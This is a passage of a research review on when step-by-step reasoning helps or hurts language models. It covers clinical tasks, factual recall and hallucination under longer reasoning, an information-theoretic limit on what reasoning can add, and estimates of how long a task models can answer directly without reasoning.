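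Step-by-step reasoning did worse on clinical text than expected from the 2024 averages. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks, including diagnosing diseases and extracting information from medical records. When asked to reason step by step, 82 of the models scored lower on average. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, and weaker models generally lost more. The losses were larger when the reasoning was long or included few of the medical concepts in the original text.

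These tasks involve finding and interpreting details more than carrying out a series of operations, so the small benefit fits the serial-computation argument. That argument doesn't explain the losses, some of which may have come from formatting. Many of the tasks required exact labels or structured lists, which a model may be more likely to get wrong after a long explanation.

### From prompted steps to trained reasoning

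The 2024 survey excluded models that had extra training in chain-of-thought reasoning. Such training could make written steps useful on more kinds of task, because it can teach a model what to write as well as to write more.

Reasoning models reason without being asked, so telling them to think step by step tests the value of an additional instruction, not the value of written steps. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 2* that the instruction brought these models only marginal gains and made them take 20–80% longer. DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, so its 2.1-point loss in the clinical study by Wu and colleagues reflects the additional instruction too.

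A better test turns a model's built-in reasoning on and off. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) did this for predicting which research ideas would succeed, a task with no agreed formal method. Thinking raised Qwen3's accuracy by about 5 points, and GPT-5 improved with a larger thinking budget, though with diminishing gains. Llama 3.1, which was only prompted to reason, fell from 30.02% to 27.38%, but on a separate test set reasoning raised its accuracy from 12.80% to 36.29%. The study is good evidence that trained reasoning can help outside symbolic tasks, and Llama's mixed results don't rule out that prompted reasoning can too.

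Comparisons between different models are much less reliable. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), reasoning models solved 19.25% of a set of Japanese riddles and other models solved 9.42%, but the reasoning models may simply have been better models. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), reasoning models scored about 2 points lower than different chat models at emotional support, which suggested that reasoning made them less suited to it. When the researchers turned thinking on and off within the same models, in 11 comparisons, they found no effect and withdrew the claim.

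Studies of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe, disagree about whether reasoning helps or hurts. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better than non-reasoning models, although prompting the non-reasoning models to write steps did help. Removing the multiple-choice options from one benchmark greatly improved the reasoning models' results, so the answer format may have caused part of their difficulty. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about reasoning.

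Larger comparisons of trained reasoning models still resemble the 2024 results. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarizes OptimalThinkingBench, a 2025 benchmark on which thinking generally helped with algorithms, graphs, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. The benchmark also includes 72 domains where thinking helped little or not at all. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models recovered from errors two to three times as often as ordinary models on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, but less often on LogiQA2, which tests logical reasoning in everyday language.

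*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites Sprague and colleagues for practical guidance but recommends chains of thought for tasks with a strong "symbolic, compositional, or multi-step structure". This broader description fits the evidence better than "symbolic" alone because it includes MuSR's murder mysteries. However, it doesn't account for whether the model can already do the steps in a single pass. A developer can find that out only by testing the model on the task with reasoning on and off.

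## Recalling facts with and without reasoning

Questions that ask only for a fact seem best suited to direct answers. A model cannot deduce where Erik Acharius was born, and in the 2024 results, much of the gain from chain-of-thought reasoning on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign. This could suggest that models should answer knowledge-centric questions directly, because a model either has the fact or lacks it.

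The rule assumes that a model can immediately produce any fact it has learned. Experiments since 2025 show that this is often false. A few hundred tokens of reasoning raise factual accuracy in most of the models tested, and they doubled GPT-5's score on one well-known benchmark. Longer reasoning adds little accuracy and often leads models to give false answers where they would otherwise have declined to answer.

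### Missing facts and facts out of reach

A model may answer a factual question wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but fails to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test that distinguishes these two causes. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

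The researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, usually about 100 words, and having it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The fact counted as stored if the model was right in more than half of its attempts on at least one of these tasks. They tested recall by asking four questions without the article. For the Oasis fact, two would ask where the band first played, in different words, and two would ask which band first played at the Boardwalk. The fact counted as recalled if the model was right in more than half of its attempts on all four questions. The models took the storage tests without reasoning and the recall tests both with and without it.

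GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. With reasoning, they failed to recall 11–12%. Increasing a model's size mostly helps by storing more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, while a growing part of the remaining errors involved facts that the model had stored.

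Rarity reduced recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of the articles and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the question reversed it. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models seem to have stored the connection in a form that let them recognize the answer but not always produce it.

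The recall test is stricter than the storage test, which exaggerates the gap between storage and recall. One success in a helpful context is enough for storage, while recall requires correct answers to all four questions. This difference alone does not easily explain the gap between popular and rare facts, because the same criteria apply to both. Developers are also likely to favor Wikipedia in training, so even the best models may have stored a much smaller share of facts from other sources.

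### Longer reasoning and flat accuracy

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) provides the main evidence for answering factual questions quickly. It tests 14 reasoning models on three sets of questions, without search or other tools. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. FACTS Parametric resembles what people type into a search engine ("highest hockey stadium in india"). FRAMES requires combining facts. For example, to name the Pink Floyd album that came out in the year Picasso died, a model needs to know when he died and when the band's albums came out.

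The researchers lengthened each model's reasoning using whatever method it supported. They raised the reasoning effort for OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini. For Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, they raised the thinking budget, which is a target number of reasoning tokens. For the smaller open models, they added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning. In most prompts, they told the model to answer only when it was sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions when given this instruction, so the researchers dropped it for those two.

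More reasoning hardly changed accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, with almost the same accuracy on all three benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 points from nearly three times as much thinking. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b (a small open-weight model from OpenAI) gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort. They gained nothing more at high effort, although their reasoning more than doubled in length again.

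Gemini 2.5 was the clearest exception. On SimpleQA, the accuracy of both its versions rose by more than 6 points as the budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, then stopped rising. The smallest budget often cut the reasoning off. One FRAMES question requires working out who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated only the new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it also calculated the year she would have turned ten, 1968, and correctly answered Harold Wilson. The extra tokens helped here because the question includes a small calculation.

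Newer models also seem to recall facts about equally well at neighboring settings near the top of the effort scale. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly at its highest effort and 67% one level lower. On Artificial Analysis' older question set, *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra's net score, which rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, was 44 at high effort and 43 one level higher. Because both comparisons are between neighboring settings, they don't show how these models would do at low effort or with no reasoning.

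### Where the extra false answers come from

Zhao and colleagues define the hallucination ratio as the share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly, with declined questions counting as neither right nor wrong. On SimpleQA, as the models reasoned for longer, this ratio rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

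Both changes came mainly from how often the models guessed, and much less from what they could recall. Of the new false answers gpt-oss-20b gave on SimpleQA at high effort, 95% were to questions it had declined at low effort. On the other two benchmarks the share was above 85%. Grok-3 mini changed in the opposite direction. Of the false answers it avoided by reasoning longer, 93.1% became "I don't know" and the rest became right answers.

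In some cases the reasoning shows how a guess turns into an answer. One question asks when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, then declined to answer. At high effort, it went through several years before settling on 2005. To support that year, it suggested that his CV might list the award under 2005, then wrote that it recalled seeing his name on the association's list for that year. It had no access to either document, and the right answer was 1993. Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked about the size of a bail bond, which was $3,000. Its reasoning summary cited CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents as agreeing on $2 million, although the model could not search.

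Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. As further evidence, they measured where the final wrong answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. These positions are relative, and the texts differ greatly in length. If the high-effort text has eight times as many tokens, the answer appears after about three times as many tokens as at low effort. The model therefore doesn't seem to have reached its answer in fewer tokens at high effort, but it did write much more afterward. The analysis also covers only wrong answers. Right answers may also appear early and then gather support, in which case the pattern would not indicate an error.

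Longer reasoning doesn't always lead to more guessing. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests how models respond when they have no knowledge to draw on. Reasoning models gave more false answers than non-reasoning models, but a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate of false answers. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate was lower at medium effort than at low effort, the opposite of its behavior on SimpleQA. At medium and high effort, the model often hit the token limit before finishing, which makes its results harder to interpret.

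### A limit on what reasoning can add

Zhao and colleagues also proved that reasoning cannot supply a missing fact. Take a question whose wording gives no clue to the answer, such as the birthday of a little-known person. Let A be the right answer, M the trained model, T everything the model writes while it works on the question, and R its final answer. These form a chain:

A → M → T → R.

The fact can influence the text only through the model's weights, and the final answer only through the text. Zhao and colleagues prove this by going through the text one step at a time. Each new query to the model depends on the text so far, and each reply depends on the query and the weights. Once the weights are fixed, nothing in the process depends further on which answer is true.

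The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M).

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, which measures how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit cuts a set of equally likely candidates in half. The inequality means that the final answer can contain no more information about the truth than the weights do, however much the model writes. This applies both to one long chain of thought and to a vote among many separate attempts.

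Fano's inequality turns this limit on information into a limit on accuracy. If there are m equally likely answers and we measure information in bits, then

P(R ≠ A) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m.

For 1,000 candidate answers, log₂ m is about 9.97. The highest accuracy that the bound allows is then as follows:

| Information in the weights | Highest accuracy allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 10.0% |
| 3 bits | 40.1% |
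| 5 bits | 60.2% |
| 9 bits or more | no limit |

The bound is loose. A model with no information can only guess, and a guess among 1,000 candidates is right 0.1% of the time, while the bound allows up to 10%. Most of the slack comes from a step in the proof that replaces a small quantity with its largest possible value, one bit.

Because the bound counts a declined question as an error, it also shows how the minimum share of false answers rises as a model becomes more willing to answer. That minimum is the share of questions answered minus the highest possible accuracy. If a model has no information about the facts in question but answers 60% of the questions, at least 50% of all its replies must be false.

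The possible answers to a real question are rarely equally likely. A model that has stored nothing about a particular Swedish botanist can still beat chance by naming a large Swedish town. Zhao and colleagues extend the bound to such cases by replacing the number of candidates with the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known. The bound is weaker when this uncertainty is lower.

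None of this favors direct answers, because a direct answer also comes from the weights. It has the same ceiling as a reasoned answer and may fall far short of it. Zhao and colleagues call a question information-limited if the weights contain too little about the answer, and compute-limited if they contain enough but the model fails to use it. The theorem rules out gains from reasoning only on information-limited questions. The researchers did not measure the information in any model's weights, so the theorem alone cannot explain why accuracy stayed flat. The storage test by Calderon and colleagues, a rough substitute for that measurement, puts the ceiling for Wikipedia facts well above what the best models recall directly.

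### Turning reasoning on

All the effort levels in the main experiment involved some reasoning, so that experiment could not test direct answers. Zhao and colleagues ran a separate comparison on six models whose reasoning they could switch off or reduce to almost nothing. Each cell in this table gives the result without reasoning, then with a small amount of it:

| | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, false | FRAMES, correct | FRAMES, false |
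|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4% | 24.5 → 14.9% | 14.6 → 64.9% | 10.4 → 15.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1% | 82.4 → 40.6% | 22.0 → 47.1% | 61.9 → 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4% | 29.1 → 48.1% | 16.9 → 32.8% | 25.1 → 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9% | 37.5 → 46.3% | 50.4 → 52.8% | 42.0 → 37.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3% | 77.1 → 30.0% | 8.3 → 17.0% | 64.3 → 37.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4% | 48.6 → 33.1% | 8.6 → 18.3% | 37.0 → 34.1% |

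GPT-5 doubled its accuracy on SimpleQA when it used an average of 477 reasoning tokens. Reasoning did not improve the two Qwen models' accuracy on SimpleQA, probably because they had stored few of the facts, but it roughly doubled their scores on FRAMES, which also requires combining facts. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SimpleQA stayed below 4%, but with reasoning it declined far more questions, which cut its false answers from 77.1% to 30.0% of all questions.

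Part of GPT-5's gain from reasoning may come from greater confidence. Its prompt included an instruction to answer only when sure, and without reasoning it declined 55% of the SimpleQA questions. It might have answered some of those correctly if instructed to try. GPT-5 mini is a clearer case because it had no such instruction and declined only 2.6% of the questions without reasoning. With reasoning, it declined 37.3%, yet its share of correct answers was 7.1 percentage points higher.

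The prompt asked for the answer on its own line but did not forbid text before it, so a model could reason in its visible reply and still use zero reasoning tokens by the reported count. Such reasoning may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50.4% on FRAMES with its thinking off, far more than the other models.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, forced three open models to answer directly by giving them an empty reasoning section. They used two older question sets, TriviaQA (trivia) and Natural Questions (Google searches). Accuracy was 6.9 points lower on average without reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, reasoning raised accuracy from 45.2% to 60.1% on TriviaQA and from 24.6% to 30.7% on Natural Questions. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained less than a point on each. These gains were much smaller than those in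 mathematics, where reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 25.9% to 80.9%.

Reasoning helps most when a model has stored a fact but has trouble recalling it, as one would expect if reasoning aids recall. Among facts that models trained to reason could not recall directly, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of those the models had stored, but at most about 20% of those they had not. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning improved recall of stored facts by 20.1 points when they were rare and 11.3 when they were popular. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on ordinary ones.

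Whether reasoning increases hallucination can depend entirely on the denominator. GPT-5's results on FRAMES give three different pictures:

| False answers as a share of | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10.4% | 15.4% |
| Questions the model attempted | 41.6% | 19.2% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 12.2% | 43.9% |

Zhao and colleagues use the first measure. The second matters to someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have received, and by that measure reasoning more than halved the risk. Artificial Analysis uses the third as its hallucination rate, which is how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting it. That rate more than tripled while the model answered over four times as many questions correctly, so a higher hallucination rate by this definition doesn't mean the model has become less accurate.

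### How reasoning reaches a stored fact

A question about someone's birthplace needs no working out, so it is not obvious why writing out reasoning should help a model answer it. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation by studying Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with reasoning on or off. They used 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks for simple facts in fixed wording.

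The researchers collected 100 answers to each question in each mode and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are right, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A model that gets a question right twice in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of 19% and a pass@50 of 75%. A high pass@k at large k shows that the model can produce the right answer, even if it rarely does.

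Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as k grew. In some cases pass@k nearly doubled, including for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA. If reasoning had only made the model choose more consistently among answers it already produced, the scores with and without reasoning would have converged at large k. About 90% of the SimpleQA questions involved a single fact, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on the complex ones. There were few complex questions, so this does not rule out a difference.

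Two findings count against luck as the main cause of gains at large k. A model that varies its guesses more will eventually hit more right answers by chance, especially when the answer is a year. But reasoning also raised accuracy on a single attempt, and Calderon and colleagues found that turning reasoning on made models trained to reason more consistently right on the same question rather than more varied.

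#### Extra computation

Some of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra tokens alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the model's greater training in reasoning mode doesn't fully explain the improvement.

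In one case, with reasoning off, the model said that the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. With reasoning on, it correctly answered 2018, although the reasoning only restated the question and planned a search it could not run. The model also answered 2018 after a long stretch of filler, but not after a single "Let me think."

In another experiment in the same paper, the model reasoned normally and was right in 27.9% of attempts on SimpleQA and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If those figures are comparable with the filler results, filler alone gave about three-quarters of the single-attempt gain on SimpleQA and more than four-fifths on EntityQuestions. Part of that gain came from the change of mode, as the result with the single phrase shows. The content of the reasoning mattered more for pass@k at large k, where filler fell clearly short of real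 reasoning at every length the researchers tried.

#### Related facts

The reasoning on these questions consisted mostly of candidate answers, search plans and related facts, and rarely included a derivation. To test whether the facts helped, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them, removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model as a list with reasoning off. This raised pass@k well above the level with a meaningless list of similar length. On EntityQuestions with reasoning mode on, replacing the reasoning with the list worked as well as the full reasoning and used far fewer tokens. The researchers call this effect factual priming, by analogy with how one idea brings related ideas to mind in people.

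The model named Jitari Malla when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right answer, Birendra. It also answered Birendra with reasoning off when the researchers gave it the list without the tenth name. With a meaningless list, it named the seventh king. This example is closer to counting than most factual questions because a list of nine kings turns the task into naming the next one, while a question about a birthplace has no such sequence.

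### False facts along the way

A model that recalls related facts can also get them wrong. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 100 reasoning texts per question, then used the same model with web search to check the facts in each text. On SimpleQA, the final answer was right in 41.4% of the texts whose facts were all true and in 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

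Hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, so such a gap would appear even if the false facts did no harm. The researchers therefore compared texts about the same question. They plotted each question's accuracy with a false fact against its accuracy without one and fitted a line, which would have a slope of 1 if false facts made no difference. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. This is weak evidence that false facts do harm, because some of the rates rest on as few as ten texts, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis pushes a fitted slope below 1 even where there is no effect.

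Keeping only the texts that stated some facts raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA from 27.9% to 30.2%, and also requiring all the stated facts to be true raised it to 31.3%. This makes little sense as a way of answering questions, since a system that can search the web to check every intermediate fact could search for the answer instead. Gekhman and colleagues suggest using the same check as a reward in training, which would teach the model to recall true facts without a later search.

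Even where reasoning raises accuracy overall, it makes some right answers wrong. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared five Qwen3 models' answers to each TriviaQA question with and without reasoning. Reasoning corrected 11.74% of Qwen3-8B's answers and turned another 7.50% from right to wrong, a net gain of about 4 points. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the figures were 10.22% and 6.27%. The new errors often followed phrases such as "But wait" or "Hmm, not sure". Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, some answers would probably have changed between two runs in the same mode, so the 7.50% likely overstates how many errors the reasoning itself caused.

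### Why a little reasoning helps and more does not

Reasoning can only recover facts that the model has stored, and a little reasoning seems to recover most of the facts that longer reasoning could. For GPT-5 on SimpleQA, Zhao and colleagues report an F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted. By the figures in the table above, this score rises from about 28% without reasoning to 53% with low effort, then stays near 52% as the reasoning becomes ten times longer. Their main experiment started at low effort, so it did not measure the initial rise for GPT-5. It measured part of the rise for Gemini 2.5, whose smallest budgets cut the reasoning short.

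Beyond that point, the remaining questions are those whose facts the model lacks or cannot recall. More computation does not keep helping. When Gekhman and colleagues varied the length of the filler on SimpleQA, pass@k improved up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. More text also gives the model more chances to recall something false or to reason its way to a guess.

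Taking the most common answer from many attempts doesn't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues tried this with five models, using up to 15 attempts per question. Accuracy hardly changed for most of them, and the largest gain was 4 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA. This is compatible with the large gains in pass@k, because a right answer that appears in 5 of 100 attempts counts as a success for pass@100 but is outvoted by a wrong answer that appears in 30. Voting did reduce false answers for all five models, mostly because it selected "I don't know" more often.

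The length of a model's reasoning in ordinary use is a poor guide to how much the reasoning helps. On TriviaQA, Ma and Hewitt found that gpt-oss-20b wrote an average of 41 tokens of reasoning before right answers and 174 before wrong ones. The model probably wrote more before wrong answers because those questions were harder for it, so the difference doesn't show that cutting the reasoning to 41 tokens would improve accuracy. The same model scored 15 points lower when it could not reason at all.

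How much a model gains from reasoning depends on how many facts it has stored and how well it can recall them directly. Gekhman and colleagues found that the weaker of their three models gained most in relative terms, since it had more to recover. Some small models gained little or nothing on pure recall, including Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA and the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Ma and Hewitt tested, probably because they had few stored facts to recall. But in the TriviaQA comparison by Wang and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained a net 7 points or so, the most of the five. GPT-5 is much stronger than any of these small models and still gained 21 points on SimpleQA, so no simple rule about model size covers all these results.

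Current models also may not be very good at using reasoning to recall facts, since developers have trained them to reason mainly about mathematics and code. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised factual accuracy by an average of 0.8 points across the four models Ma and Hewitt tested, even though all four were already reasoning. Ma and Hewitt then trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which it had not trained on. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

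The trained model's reasoning was only slightly longer than the original's, at 107 tokens instead of 94, and did not look better. Often the right answer came sooner. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on an invented Pakistani writer. The trained model wrote only "Answer: Rudyard Kipling". Training may therefore have improved something close to direct recall. Ma and Hewitt also trained the model on bare answers with a stock phrase in place of reasoning, and it reached only about 26% on TriviaQA, well below the 45.2% the original model scored with reasoning blocked, on a slightly different measure. This training probably went badly, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better method could make direct recall as good as recall with reasoning.

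### When the answer has to come from outside

The model needs another source for a fact that is missing from its weights. In the theorem by Zhao and colleagues, a search engine adds information at the start of the chain, so the upper bound rises from I(A; M) to the information in the model and the search results together. Longer reasoning can then help again, because the model has new information to work with.

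In one test, GPT-5 mini attempted 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. One question asks for the title of an animated film from the 1980s. The only clues are that a 2023 article discussed the film's allegorical theme, and that the article's author shares a name with a winner of a particular architecture medal. With a search tool, raising the reasoning effort increased accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0% of all questions. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the highest effort as at the lowest, but its accuracy did not change and its false answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

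These questions were chosen because their answers are hard to find, so they show search at its most useful, but unnecessary searches can do harm. If a model could detect whether it lacked a fact or had only failed to recall it, it would search in the first case and reason briefly in the second. The Mylopoulos question suggests that gpt-oss-20b's confidence is a poor guide to which case applies, since more reasoning made it more confident in an answer that was twelve years off.

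## Strong models on tasks of moderate difficulty

Whether a task is moderately difficult depends on the model. We call a task moderate for a model if it would take a person some work but the model usually gets it right without written steps. Grade-school word problems were too hard to count as moderate for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that Kurtulush tested, which got 39.9% of GSM8K right when answering directly. They are moderate for GPT-6 Astra, which gets 97% of similar problems right.

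Reasoning adds little to a strong model's accuracy on moderately difficult tasks, because the model makes few mistakes without it. Reasoning may even lower accuracy slightly, but the evidence for that is much weaker, and some of it comes from experiments whose "direct" answers probably contained reasoning.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

The time a task takes a person gives a common scale for comparing what models can do directly. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarizes *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper they wrote with 18 others. They define a model's no-reasoning time horizon as the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time without written reasoning.

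The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. They used prompts and output format restrictions to stop the models from reasoning before answering. The human times assume a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some came from existing data or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest.

For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to its success rate and the logarithm of the human time. If t is the time a task takes a person, the curve has the form

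P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ˢ).

H is the time horizon, and s sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the model succeeds half the time.

A second scale measures a question's difficulty in reasoning tokens instead of human time. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini attempted each question eight times, and the difficulty was the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a correct attempt. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes on the first scale and about 1,500 tokens on the second, meaning that it could directly answer about half of the questions for which o3-mini needed 1,500 tokens.

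The time horizon for direct answers has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. METR earlier found a doubling time of 182 days for software agents free to reason. If both trends continued, the ratio between the two horizons would double about once a year. Models could then answer more and more tasks directly while the advantage of reasoning on the longest tasks kept growing. This comparison is rough because the two trends come from very different tasks, but Ward and colleagues also conclude that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning.

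### GPT-6 Astra's direct answers

In September 2026, the same project tested GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks and published the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. The system prompt told Astra not to plan or check its work and to begin its reply with the final answer. Astra used no hidden reasoning tokens.

The last column of this table shows Astra's best scores at any reasoning effort, taken from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A dash marks a benchmark missing from the announcement.

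| | GPT-5.5, direct | Astra, direct | Astra, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1k (grade-school mathematics) | 84% | 97% | – |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | – |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64% | 89% | 96.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% | 95.0% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | – |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | – |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3% | 15% | – |
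| Test-case prediction (programming) | 54% | 98% | – |

GSM1k consists of new problems modeled on GSM8K, so that memorized answers would not help. On these problems, reasoning could now raise Astra's score by at most 3 points. On GPQA Diamond, Astra scored about 7 points higher with reasoning than without it. This gap is approximate because OpenAI ran its own tests and may have used a slightly different set of questions.

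The two models answered under different conditions. GPT-5.5 answered each question eight times and Astra only once, and the researchers chose Astra's system prompt because it helped suppress reasoning. But a different prompt is unlikely to explain gains of 25 to 64 points. When Ariel and colleagues tried six wordings, accuracy on forced answers varied by little more than 2 points.

#### Differences between tasks

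Astra's horizon is about 24 minutes for competition mathematics, 6 minutes for ARC-AGI-2, 90 seconds for sudoku and 15 seconds for KenKen. Astra can therefore fail to answer a puzzle directly that takes a person two minutes, even though it can solve many mathematics problems that take ten. It followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, so it can carry out some serial steps before it answers. A sudoku can require many more, since a solver often has to try a number, follow its consequences and go back if it doesn't work.

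This variation makes a single horizon for all tasks hard to interpret. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and few tasks in the set were long enough to make it fail consistently. When the researchers fitted the usual curve to the 31 benchmarks with short answers, they got a horizon of 2.5 hours. The 95% interval started at 13 minutes and had no meaningful upper bound.

They then added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score 0% on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. A commenter objected that the fitted curve does not predict these zeros. The researchers replied that the curve is uninformative when a model gets nearly everything right, and that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would probably fail longer versions.

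The result depends heavily on how many imaginary benchmarks the researchers add. Adding three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, gives a median estimate of 43 minutes, while adding twenty that start at 1 hour gives 13 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra has nearly solved, instead of adding imaginary ones, gives 9 minutes. The researchers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, and they cite an estimate of 30 minutes from the UK AI Security Institute for mathematics alone.

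Even the claim that Astra's horizon is longer than GPT-5.5's is less certain than these figures suggest, because GPT-5.5's interval ran from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence of improvement. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on all the mathematics, science and puzzle benchmarks.

#### Reliability above 50%

A 50% success rate is too low for most practical uses. Astra's horizon at 80% reliability is only about 1.5 minutes, with an interval from 29 seconds to 4.5 minutes. Removing the imaginary tasks also changes this figure much less, lowering it to 1 minute.

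The large difference between the two horizons follows from the shape of the curve. Its slope, s, is 0.554. At 80% reliability, the model gets four answers right for each one wrong, so

(H/t)^0.554 = 4, which gives t = H / 12.2.

Dividing 18.7 minutes by 12.2 gives the horizon of about 1.5 minutes. By the same calculation, Astra would reach 95% reliability only on tasks that take a person five or six seconds. But it got 97% of the GSM1k problems right, and those take most people far longer. The curve averages over tasks on which Astra is nearly perfect and tasks on which it usually fails, so a developer would need to measure accuracy on a particular task to know whether direct answers are reliable enough for it.

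### How much filler text adds

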